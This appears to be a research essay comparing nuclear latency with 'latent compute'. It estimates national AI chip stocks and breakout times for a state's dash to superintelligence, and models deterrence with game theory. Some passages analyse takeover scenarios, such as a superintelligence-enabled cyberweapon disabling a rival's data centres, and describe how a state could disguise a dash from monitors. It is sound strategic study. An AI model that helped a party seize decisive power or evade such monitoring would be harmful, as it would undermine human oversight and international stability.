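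Fuhrmann concludes that enrichment and reprocessing plants can make a country safer, because by the time a country has them, it usually has many nuclear sites and may have secret ones. Iran was a good test of this because it had at least five known sites an attacker would want to destroy, including an enrichment plant at Fordow, about 300 feet below a mountain. Former president Rafsanjani had said that attacking Iran would be "foolhardy" once it had mastered the fuel cycle. In June 2025 Israel attacked anyway, starting a twelve-day war in which the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

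It is unclear how much of the programme survived the damage to those sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that just before the war Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is most of the way to weapons grade. In the months after the war, its inspectors could not verify where this material was. Iran's engineers also still knew how to build centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Fuhrmann thinks a country with such knowledge can rebuild its sites in a few years. Eisenstadt, a military analyst at the Washington Institute, wrote after the war that much would depend on whether Israel and the United States could turn their military gains into a better agreement or otherwise stop Iran from rebuilding. So the attack on Iran clearly shows that latency can fail to deter, but it is weaker evidence that attacking a mature programme works.

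Hostility and perceived intent better explain which nuclear programs were attacked. Israel had fought both Iraq and Syria, and after the Osiraq raid Prime Minister Begin said that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and used them to cause another Holocaust. Israel did not attack Algeria, which may also have wanted nuclear weapons but had never fought a major war with Israel. Hostility can't be the full explanation, though, because Japan has tense relations with two neighbours and neither has attacked its nuclear plants.

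The attacker's expectations about success and retaliation help to explain the difference. An attack on Japan would risk a war with the United States, whereas Israel could destroy the Iraqi and Syrian reactors in single raids against states that had no nuclear weapons. Political consequences can matter even when a raid looks easy. In 2007 President George W. Bush thought that American aircraft could easily destroy the Syrian reactor, but he refused Israel's request to do it because he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning. Israel, which felt more threatened, bombed the reactor itself. Most plausibly, hostility determines which programmes a government considers attacking, and the expected success and consequences then affect whether it attacks.

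In August 2026, more than a year after the war with Iran, Fuhrmann still considered Germany, the Netherlands and Japan well placed to benefit from latency (*Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, 2026). All three can make fissile material, and few people think they are trying to build a bomb. But they are also American allies, so if nobody attacks them, it will be hard to tell whether latency was part of the reason.

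### The states missing from the record

A government that expects an attack may decide not to become latent. Suppose ten countries could build enrichment plants. Five each have a hostile neighbour with a 40 percent chance of bombing any plant they build, and the other five have no serious enemies. If all ten build plants, we should expect two attacks, a rate of 20 percent. But if four of the five exposed countries foresee the danger and don't build, only six countries become latent, and we should expect 0.4 attacks, a rate of about 7 percent. Latency would then look fairly safe in the data because most of the countries at risk of attack had avoided it.

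Early attacks create a similar problem. Syria was building a reactor but had no known enrichment or reprocessing plant, so on the usual definition it wasn't latent when Israel attacked. A study that compares latent states with all others would count this as an attack on a state without latency, which would make latency look safer. Yet Israel attacked to stop Syria from getting closer to a bomb.

States can also hide their nuclear equipment. Libya moved its centrifuges to another site in 2002 because it feared a preventive strike, and before the 1991 Gulf War an Iraqi scientist buried centrifuge components under a rose bush in his garden. Hiding equipment may help it survive an attack, but a rival can't be deterred by equipment it doesn't know about. If researchers don't know about it either, they will wrongly record the country as having no latency in those years.

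Another bias works in the opposite direction, because countries often become interested in the bomb when they are already in danger. South Korea's weapons programme followed a series of North Korean provocations, and Iran began to militarize its programme during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. These countries would have had more disputes than average even if they had never built anything nuclear, so a simple comparison could make latency look like the cause of conflicts that began before it. Fuhrmann compares changes over time, which removes constant differences between countries but can't fully account for a threat that gets worse just as a country decides to build a plant. The two biases could partly cancel out, but nobody knows which is larger.

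### What the nuclear record can say about compute

In most of these cases, one state was weaker than its opponent, or at least could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Because the United States and China both can, a strike by either on the other's data centres would carry a risk of nuclear retaliation that Israel did not face when it bombed Osiraq. China is also expanding its arsenal, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Planning for the Unthinkable* (2025) cites as one reason for renewed debate about how states would use nuclear weapons.

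The few cases involving nuclear-armed targets are more relevant. Some members of the American elite called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities during a border crisis in 1969. Neither attack took place. Libya wanted to raid Israel's Dimona nuclear plant after the Osiraq attack but could not find a partner. Iraq did fire missiles at Dimona in 1991, when a war was already under way, but they landed far from the plant. These cases suggest that nuclear weapons make open attacks much less likely but do not stop governments from considering them. The sample is small, and the cases provide weaker evidence about covert sabotage, which a state might hope to carry out without starting a war.

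Data centres also lack one protection that nuclear plants have. Bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material, which gives attackers a reason to leave mature programmes alone. Bombing a working AI cluster would not carry that risk, though attackers might still worry about killing its staff or cutting off its customers.

The finding about restraint is probably the most useful for AI, since it concerns how rivals interpret equipment with both civilian and military uses. But restraint may be harder to show with chips. A latent nuclear state can reassure its rivals by avoiding steps that only a bomb programme needs, such as preparing a test site. A company that moves its chips from serving customers to AI research may not have to take any step that distinctive.

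## How quickly and how visibly could existing compute be turned to a dash for superintelligence?

The United States has enough AI chips to do the computation for a very large training run in about a month, and China could probably do the same run in two or three. These are not estimates of how long a dash for superintelligence would take, because nobody knows how much computation it would need, and reorganising the chips and doing the research could easily take longer than the run. Rivals would also find a dash hard to recognise, because the buildings and power lines would look the same after it began. Any visible signs, such as customers losing access to a service, could also have ordinary business causes.

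### How many chips does each country have?

Analysts count AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. In *AI Chip Owners*, the research organisation Epoch AI converts other chips by comparing their peak rate of 8-bit operations with the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

By the end of 2025, vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Because chips take months to install, only 12 to 16 million of them were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a 2.6-fold rise in capacity over a year. If that growth continued, total sales would reach around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

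A country's share of AI compute depends on whether you count the chips located there or the chips its companies own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts by location, mainly from customs records. Its October 2026 estimate puts 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad.

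The two American figures are close mostly by coincidence, since American companies also run data centres in other countries. For a dash, location is probably the better guide to what compute a government can command, because it can send officials to a building on its own soil. But as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, customers can use many of these machines remotely, so a company in one country may be using a cluster in another.

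China's total is much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, gives two independent estimates of the total. One writer added up chip supplies and Western cloud access and got about 2.7 million, and another added up workloads and got about 2.8 million. By October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million, about 1 million of it in foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November, estimates that rented chips number roughly 1.2 million and make up about a fifth of the total, which implies a total nearer 6 million.

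Chinese officials measure computing power in exaflops instead (one exaflop is 10^18 operations per second). One official told a conference that the country had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of September 2026, according to 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). That equals about 2.6 million H100s if the official meant 16-bit operations, which an H100 does at about 10^15 per second, or half that if the official meant 8-bit operations. Even the higher figure is well below the outside estimates, perhaps because officials leave out smuggled and rented chips.

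A range of 4 to 6 million for China in late 2026 seems reasonable, but a Chinese government planning a dash could not rely on all of that compute. The US government could cut off most of the rented compute, and in November 2026 it began requiring licences to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

### Where are the chips, and what do they do?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that 13 large American data centres held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, or about 15 percent of the world's total. The largest site is now Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which SpaceX owns. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia held 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, or 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 holds about 1.2 million. China has many sites of moderate size. Official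 figures list 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each, although many of those chips are slower than an H100.

It is harder to find out what the chips are doing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned the chips. OpenAI used the most, at 1.7 million H100-equivalents (90 percent interval 1.3 to 2.2 million), followed by Google DeepMind with 1.6 million, Anthropic with 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs with 1.0 million and SpaceXAI with 0.6 million. The total, about 6.1 million, is probably less than half of what was running worldwide. Most of the rest serves cloud customers and smaller AI companies or runs the recommender systems that choose adverts and posts.

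In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users and about half for research and development. In 2024, research and development took the larger share, and most of that compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

These figures allow a rough estimate of American latent capacity at the end of 2025. If all five developers divided their compute as OpenAI did, they used about 3 million H100-equivalents for research. Applying the 72 percent share to the world's running chips puts 9 to 12 million in the United States. A government that redirected all of them could therefore have tripled or quadrupled the compute used for frontier research. With the square-root returns in Gan's model, this would have nearly doubled the pace of progress.

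There is only a rough guess of how much of China's AI compute is idle. ChinaTalk's workload estimate has about 430,000 H100-equivalents serving users and 130,000 for training. It reaches a total of 2.8 million by assuming that only 20 percent of the installed fleet is working at any moment, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet fully online. If the working share were 30 percent, the total would be 1.9 million, and if it were 10 percent, it would be 5.6 million. The idle share matters for a dash because a government can use idle chips without taking anything away from customers.

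### How long would a training run take?

A simple formula gives a first approximation of breakout time:

**breakout time = time to redirect the chips + operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)**

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so 40 percent is a reasonable figure for a well-run training job.

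Suppose a state wants to do a training run of 10^28 floating-point operations, about 500 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 percent of that, a million chips do 4 × 10^20 operations per second. They would finish the run in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, and five million chips would finish it in about 58 days.

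The same calculation for the stocks above, leaving out the time to redirect them, gives:

| Chips | How counted | H100-equivalents | Days for 10^28 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, August 2026 | Location | 81,000 | About 3,600 |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | Location | 1.2 million | About 240 |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Use | 1.7 million | About 170 |
| China, October 2026 | Access, including rented chips | 4.6 million | About 63 |
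| Five American developers, December 2025 | Use | 6.1 million | About 47 |
| United States, end of 2025 | Location, running chips only | 9 to 12 million | About 24 to 32 |

The estimates are for different dates, which makes China's position look better than it is. If the American stock also grew 2.6-fold during 2026, the last row would fall to 9 to 12 days. All the times would halve if the developer could train with 8-bit operations, which an H100 does about twice as fast.

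Very little is known about how long redirecting the chips would take. Stopping their existing work can be quick. ChinaTalk reported that a letter from the US government took Anthropic's Claude Fable model offline in a single day in June 2026. A whole site can also change users without new construction. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceX data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 that it needed about three months to get newly delivered hardware working, and later that it needed only weeks. A cluster that is already running can skip most of that setup, but engineers would still have to move data, adapt software and find the faults that appear when machines start an unfamiliar job.

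If redirecting the chips takes 30 days, the total time including the run is about 320 days with 1 million chips, 88 days with 5 million and 42 days with 25 million. With 25 million chips, the run takes only 12 days, so doubling the number of chips would save just 6 days, while halving the time to redirect them would save 15. For a country with as many chips as the United States, how quickly it can redirect its chips therefore probably matters more than how many it has. Practising would make redirecting them faster, but a rival might well see the practice as preparation for a dash.

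### Why the formula is only a first approximation

The formula treats a million chips in fifty cities as equal to a million in one building. During training, each group of chips repeatedly works on part of the data and then shares its results with the others to update the same model, and the slowest connection can delay them all. Fast cables inside a building make this exchange manageable, but links between cities carry much less data. Epoch AI notes that even the buildings at a single data centre may not be networked together. If spreading a run across many sites cut utilization from 40 to 20 percent, the 58-day run would take 116 days.

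This would hurt China more, because its known sites are smaller. On paper, Horinger alone would need almost ten years. China has been working on the problem, and Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that a network linking 40 Chinese cities is 98 percent as efficient as a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services, and its post is weak evidence that the network could train a frontier model at that efficiency.

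Mixed hardware causes similar problems. Almost 4 million of Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents are its own TPUs, which need different software from Nvidia's chips. A government order would therefore be far from enough to add them to a run designed for Nvidia hardware.

However, a dash could consist of months of intelligence recursion, the AI-run research that MAIM is meant to deter, rather than one huge run. A thousand experiments of 10^25 operations each add up to the same 10^28, but each would need only about 10,000 H100s for a month. Scattered sites could do this work well, and many of China's 52 large centres might manage such an experiment on their own, though more slowly. The AIs doing the research would run on the kind of chips now used to answer customers' questions, perhaps with very little reconfiguration.

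On the other hand, extra chips can't shorten some research steps. If a dash needs thirty rounds of experiments, each round takes at least five days, and each depends on the results of the one before, the dash takes at least 150 days. The formula would greatly underestimate the time needed by a country with tens of millions of chips.

Better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed. If researchers found a method that was twice as efficient, the 58-day run would take 29 days on the same chips. The Institute for Progress, as relayed by ServerNews, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, but that Chinese models are only six or seven months behind. The think tank attributes this small gap partly to distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation would help less in a dash to get ahead of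 everyone, because there would be no better model to copy, so the gap overstates how well China could do in such a dash with few chips.

### How chips differ from enriched uranium

The nuclear version of this calculation is more reliable, because physics fixes the amount of material a bomb needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as the amount from which a state might make a bomb. Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium before the 2025 war contained over nine times that. Other governments knew roughly how much material Iran would need, even if they could disagree about how fast it would enrich its stock further. No such figure exists for chips, so the 10^28 operations in the example could be too high or too low by a factor of a hundred, and the estimated time would change in proportion.

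Uranium for ordinary reactors also has to be enriched further before a state can use it in a bomb. Reactor fuel usually contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235 and weapons use about 90 percent, and inspectors can measure whether a state has done the extra enrichment. By contrast, the same chip can be used to generate marketing emails and, later that day, to train a new model. Millions of businesses also use chips every day, so a government cannot store them under seal, as it could with spare uranium, without giving up the income that paid for them.

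Finally, chips age quickly, whereas uranium-235 keeps for hundreds of millions of years. The Institute for Progress finds that past generations of chips have stayed in use for frontier training for about four years, but their relative value falls sooner. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold each year, a country that holds 10 percent of it and stops buying will have less than 4 percent after one year and about 1.5 percent after two, even if none of its chips break. Maintaining latent compute therefore requires a continuing supply of new chips, which export controls can restrict, as well as electricity to run them. A count of a rival's chips also goes out of date much faster than a count of its uranium.

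### What could an outsider see?

Outsiders can see a large data centre fairly well. Epoch AI used satellite images to follow the construction of Horinger, and judged that buildings were operating when it saw blurred colours over spinning cooling fans, water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside. It estimated the site's power from the cooling equipment, then estimated its compute from the power and reports about the chips. Globaia's *The Build-out* maps 86 sites from Epoch's data, but only 3 are in China, because open sources can verify so few there. Intelligence agencies presumably know of more.

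A cooling fan spins the same way whether the chips below it are serving customers or training a successor model. Power use might offer a hint, since customer demand rises by day and falls at night, while a training run draws power around the clock. But an operator could easily hide the difference by routinely running training jobs at night, and many have a good commercial reason to do so anyway.

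In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who studies government secrecy, argues that states can't observe each other's AI work well enough for MAIM to succeed. He worries about two kinds of error. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a new model architecture and do nothing until China had already won.

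He gives four reasons to expect such errors. First, MAIM's proponents rely too much on compute, chips and data centres, when new algorithms, architectures and ways of learning from less data could matter as much. For example, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 because the company had built it so cheaply. Second, progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to report and governments to discuss. Third, the work is spread over many sites and laboratories, with at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone. Fourth, spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its methods, so monitoring could raise tensions. The rival also has strong reason to spread false information about its progress.

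Arnold expects these uncertainties to reinforce each other. A government that suspects its rival is close to superintelligence can wait for better evidence or attack, and it will lean towards attacking if it thinks missing a real breakthrough would be fatal. Its rival knows this and may attack first.

Arnold is right about algorithms, though R1 is a weaker example than he suggests, because it showed that a company could come close to the leaders with less hardware without overtaking them. His point about dispersed sites fits research better than it fits a single giant run, for which a state would want its biggest clusters, and rivals know where most of the American ones are. But latent compute is in one respect a worse problem than the one he describes. In his example, officials misread what the chips are for. With latent compute, they could read it correctly, watch a real cloud service serve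 customers for two years, and still face a dash on the same chips a week later. Counting the chips more accurately would not help, because their number would not change.

Inspectors inside the building could in principle see what satellites can't, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains why governments are unlikely to let them in. Inspectors have to look closely when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard for outsiders to tell apart, and if the technology is deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy, a close look exposes a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement. AI has both problems, so inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also reveal secrets that neither side would accept losing.

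To find out whether a cluster is serving chatbots or running automated research, an inspector would probably want to see the software and the records of each job, which are what a developer most wants to hide from competitors. The number of chips at a site and the power it draws are less sensitive, but they wouldn't show what the cluster is being used for. By contrast, a nuclear inspector can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample without learning how to design a warhead.

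### Signs that a state had redirected its chips

Customers should still notice a large enough dash. OpenAI's products have around a billion users, and serving them took about half of its compute in 2025. If that half moved to research, users and foreign governments would notice within minutes. A partial switch would slow answers and lower usage limits. If a government took over cloud capacity, thousands of companies would complain that their contracts had been broken.

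AI services also go offline or stop taking new customers for reasons other than a dash for superintelligence. Claude Fable went offline in June 2026 because of a government order. The Chinese developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions after launching its K3 model because it was running out of servers, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a rival will dash this year. Suppose also that a dash would cause a visible withdrawal of service nine times out of ten, and that in half of all years without a dash some developer withdraws a service for another reason. After seeing a withdrawal, the analyst should raise the estimate only to 1.8 percent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 49.5)). If the year passes without one, the estimate should fall to 0.2 percent. So a withdrawal by itself should cause little alarm,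 while a year without one is fairly good evidence that no large dash is under way.

That reassurance depends on the rival having few chips to spare. The United States probably has few, since demand raised rental prices for AI chips by about 30 percent in 2026, according to Epoch AI. An American dash would have to take capacity from existing users, and the price of the rest would jump. If around 80 percent of Chinese chips are idle at a given moment, China could begin a dash without disturbing any customers. Some of those idle chips may not work yet, but even if only a quarter of them were usable, a dash would be harder to spot in China than in the United States.

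Recommender systems are another source of chips that could be moved with few people noticing. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought that about half of Meta's AI compute went to these systems. If Meta moved some of it to research, Instagram would choose posts and adverts a little less well. Users might not notice, but advertisers probably would, and investors would see the effect in the next quarter's results.

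A government could also avoid a sudden change by moving compute gradually. OpenAI's division of compute between research and customers shifted noticeably between 2024 and 2025 in the normal course of business. The transfer of Colossus 1 gave another frontier developer the use of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the press covered it as a commercial deal. A state that moved a few percent of its chips into research each month, through contracts like that one, could have a much larger research programme within a year without any single step looking like the start of a dash.

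## Would a rival's latent compute deter a dash?

A rival's latent compute could deter a dash if the rival had about as many chips as the dasher and noticed the dash in time. A much smaller stock would probably deter little, unless extra chips speed up research only modestly. The rival would also have to be willing to respond to one dangerous project by starting another, and it may not be if it is very worried about losing control of its own AI.

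### How long would the dasher be alone?

A dash is worthwhile only if the dasher leads for long enough to make its position permanent, for instance by building defences that make its rival's nuclear missiles useless. A counter-dash could end the lead before then.

This argument is a reconstruction. Its nearest published equivalent is Gan's model of a restart after cheating, in which the countries have signed an agreement and pay for monitoring. A threatened counter-dash might have to deter a dash without an agreement or monitoring.

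The formula for a nuclear cheater's monopoly applies here too, with an extra term for redirecting the chips:

**lead = detection time + redirection time + rival's completion time − dasher's completion time**

Time is counted from when the dasher's chips begin the new work, because the dasher can prepare beforehand. Detection time includes the time the rival's government takes to decide what to do.

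Suppose the rival needs 20 days to notice the dash and 15 to redirect its chips, and each side needs 60 days to complete a dash. The dasher finishes on day 60 and the rival on day 95, a lead of 35 days. A rival with a fifth of the compute might need 300 days to complete its dash, which makes the lead 275 days. If the dasher needs 180 days after finishing to make its advantage irreversible, it fails against the equal rival and succeeds against the weaker one.

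These durations are only illustrative. When the two sides have equal stocks, their completion times cancel, so the lead is the time the rival takes to respond. When the stocks are very unequal, the difference in completion times matters much more.

That difference depends on how much speed extra chips add. The weaker rival would need 300 days if a fifth of the chips gave a fifth of the speed. With the square-root returns in Gan's model, it would need only 134 days, and the lead would be 109 days, which is too short for the dasher.

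| Rival's compute, relative to the dasher's | Lead if speed is proportional to compute | Lead if speed grows with the square root of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 35 days | 35 days |
| Half | 95 days | 60 days |
| A fifth | 275 days | 109 days |
| A seventh | 395 days | 134 days |
| A sixteenth | 935 days | 215 days |

To keep the dasher's lead under 180 days, a rival needs about 29 percent of the dasher's compute in the proportional case and about 9 percent in the square-root case. China has roughly 14 percent of the American stock if you count chips by location, and about 6 percent on the Institute for Progress's estimate of training compute. It is therefore unclear whether Chinese latent compute could deter an American dash, since China has enough only in the square-root case with chips counted by location.

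American latent compute looks much more effective against a Chinese dash. If China needed 60 days and the United States started 35 days late with seven times the compute, the United States would finish 16 days before China with proportional returns and 2 days before it with square-root returns. Gan gets a similar result for a generic leader and follower. In Gan's model, a leader that pauses for the full 36 months while the follower secretly advances and overtakes it still reaches the end of the capability scale first, in month 39.6.

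### Would the rival notice in time?

An equal rival could take up to 165 days to notice and still finish within the 180 days. This generous allowance would cover some of the slow, commercially disguised chip transfers that outsiders would find hard to recognise. However, a 60-day dash would end long before day 165, and a rival that noticed only then would be starting its own dash against a state that already had superintelligence.

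Unreliable detection can still deter a secret dash because the dasher risks ending up in a contested race. In Gan's main example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an unanswered breakout at 3.2 and a contested race at 1.0. If the rival has a 32 percent chance of responding in time, a secret breakout is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as restraint. The threat of a response can therefore deter even if it would fail about two times out of three. However, a government that misjudged the odds and dashed anyway would probably succeed.

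Monitoring might not even provide a 32 percent chance of finding a secret programme in time. In the same example, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for takes 18 months on average to find one. If a six-month lead is decisive between equals, the chance of finding it in time is only 28 percent, and an agreement can't hold even at the start. If a decisive lead is twelve months, the chance is 49 percent at first, and an agreement can hold for about a year.

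The worked example looks safer mainly because the rival notices in 20 days, rather than Gan's 18 months. Gan's figure follows from an assumed cost of monitoring, and neither figure is evidence of what intelligence agencies could do. But switching from one to the other is enough to reverse the conclusion.

More latent compute on both sides would not necessarily make the standoff safer. Suppose a lead between equals becomes decisive after as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so after a two-year pause a secret programme could make that much progress in under four months. If both stocks grow equally, the 35-day lead in the worked example stays the same, but the dasher can make much more progress in those 35 days.

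### Following a published model and matching a secret one

A Chinese counter-dash would probably succeed later than the 180-day mark suggested by the gap of six or seven months between Chinese and American models. That gap is between models that companies sell to the public, and Chinese developers would find it much harder to distil a model that the US government kept secret, or to read about its methods.

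Gan divides a follower's progress into its own research and diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, 10.6 percent in the main calibration, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. That is why a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing.

The calibration uses six-month and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These figures imply that diffusion supplies about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. In a simpler version of the calculation, that share would be 94 percent with a lag of four months and 58 percent with a lag of eight.

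Without diffusion, the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same level of capability. A dash that took the leader 60 days would take this follower about 460 days, and the lead would be around 430 days. The 13 percent figure comes from assumed inputs and may be too low. If research pace depended only on the square root of compute, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute would move at 38 percent of the leader's pace. The present gap still seems to understate how far behind a follower could fall once the leader stopped publishing.

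The gap may also overstate the problem, because it reflects companies with ordinary budgets and customers to serve. A government that redirected every chip in the country could move faster.

Theft could shorten the lead much more. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that a rival might steal the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. In the worked example, a rival that stole them on day 70 would cut the lead to 10 days, whether it had started with equal compute or a fifth as much. The rival would still need chips to run the stolen model, so latent compute would have some value even to a country that could not train a comparable model itself.

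Better security would reduce this risk for the dasher, but Katzke and Futerman think rivals who could not spy on the project might intervene militarily instead.

### Would a short lead grow?

A 35-day lead is worth much more if AI is improving quickly. Gan's capability scale runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A full-speed programme takes 18 months to cover the scale and completes the second half in the last three months. By the model's equations, a programme 35 days behind on the same path trails by about 1.5 percent of the scale near the beginning and 28 percent at the end.

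That acceleration is an assumption of the model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in compute or human staff. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Progress accelerates if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 percent, through these and other links.

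On the available data, they calculate that this requires research productivity to rise by at least 15 percent for each point that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that gain compounds at 9 percent per point, whereas 15 percent per point would have required a roughly ninefold gain.

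Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the evidence up to September 2026 is against a self-sustaining acceleration. They also think the return on each point has been rising, and call the calculation very rough.

I am cautious about applying this result to a dash, because the condition holds compute fixed and a dash would suddenly add a great deal of it. Cunningham and colleagues list compute shortages among the main reasons acceleration might stall, and a country with a large latent stock could postpone that shortage. They also warn that under acceleration, small gaps in skill could become large gaps in power between states.

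Secrecy may put the dasher at a disadvantage, though. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can become self-amplifying across organisations that share improvements, even when it would not within any of them alone. A secret dasher could still read what others published, but it would lose the improvements others might have made by building on its work. The paper also suggests that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress speed up, so a rival that waited for a sudden jump in capability could respond too late.

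Katzke and Futerman argue that a leader could gain a decisive military advantage only through an extremely rapid or discontinuous jump. If progress were gradual, other states would see where it was heading, and knowledge would spread across borders. The threat of a counter-dash matters most when the pace of progress is between gradual and explosive, because a dash gains little under gradual progress even if nobody answers it, and 35 days may be enough to win under explosive progress.

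Nobody knows how long a state would need to make its advantage irreversible. Hendrycks and colleagues list some weapons that superintelligence might provide, including sensors that could find submarines and a missile defence that could stop a retaliatory strike. Manufacturing and deploying these would probably take more than 35 days, even if an AI designed them overnight.

They also list a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, which might be ready much sooner. On day 60 of the worked example, the equal rival is 25 days into its own run. If the dasher's new AI could shut down the rival's data centres, the rival might never finish its counter-dash, in which case the lead would not end on day 95. The lead formula leaves this out, just as the simplest case for virtual arsenals leaves out attacks on the workshops. This omission is probably the argument's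 weakest point. The rival could still threaten nuclear retaliation, but it would have lost the deterrent it was relying on.

### Two models of the race

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two identical countries, one of which will get AGI first. Both countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

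The country that finishes first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the other finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to account for the risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on whether the expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is greater than c.

If the gain is greater, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. If the cost is greater, they are in a coordination game. Mutual restraint and a race are then both stable, because each country wants to do whatever it expects the other to do.

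For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.3 × 80 = 24, and mutual restraint is worth 60 to each country. If c is 10, accelerating alone is worth 74, so restraint collapses. If c is 40, accelerating alone is worth only 44, and restraint can hold.

The model has no counter-dash, but you can represent latent compute by raising x, because a country that can switch its chips quickly is more likely to win after a late start. If x rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the gain from accelerating alone falls from 24 to 8, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game even with c at 10. This supports the stabilizing view, though the countries still need a way to convince each other that they will hold back.

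Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated version, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round. In one strategy, both countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. This is close to a counter-dash delayed by one round. With the numbers above, c at 10 and interim profits that don't depend on pace, the threat works if the chance of AGI arriving before the other country can respond is below about 42 percent. A slow response or a fast dash could push the chance above that.

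Restraint is also easier to sustain if countries earn more by holding back than by racing, and chips that serve customers may well earn more than chips used in a dash. But this commercial income matters less as AGI gets closer, because countries have fewer rounds left in which to earn it.

People who justify a race to superintelligence assume that it would give a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and want to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is self-defeating. It could provoke a war, it leaves little time to learn how to control the AI, and even success would give a few people inside the winning country enormous power. They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", a coordination game in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

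Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. (Their table has to be read with the column player's payoff first; otherwise restraint would be best whatever the other state did.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. They therefore think verification could be far from perfect and still work.

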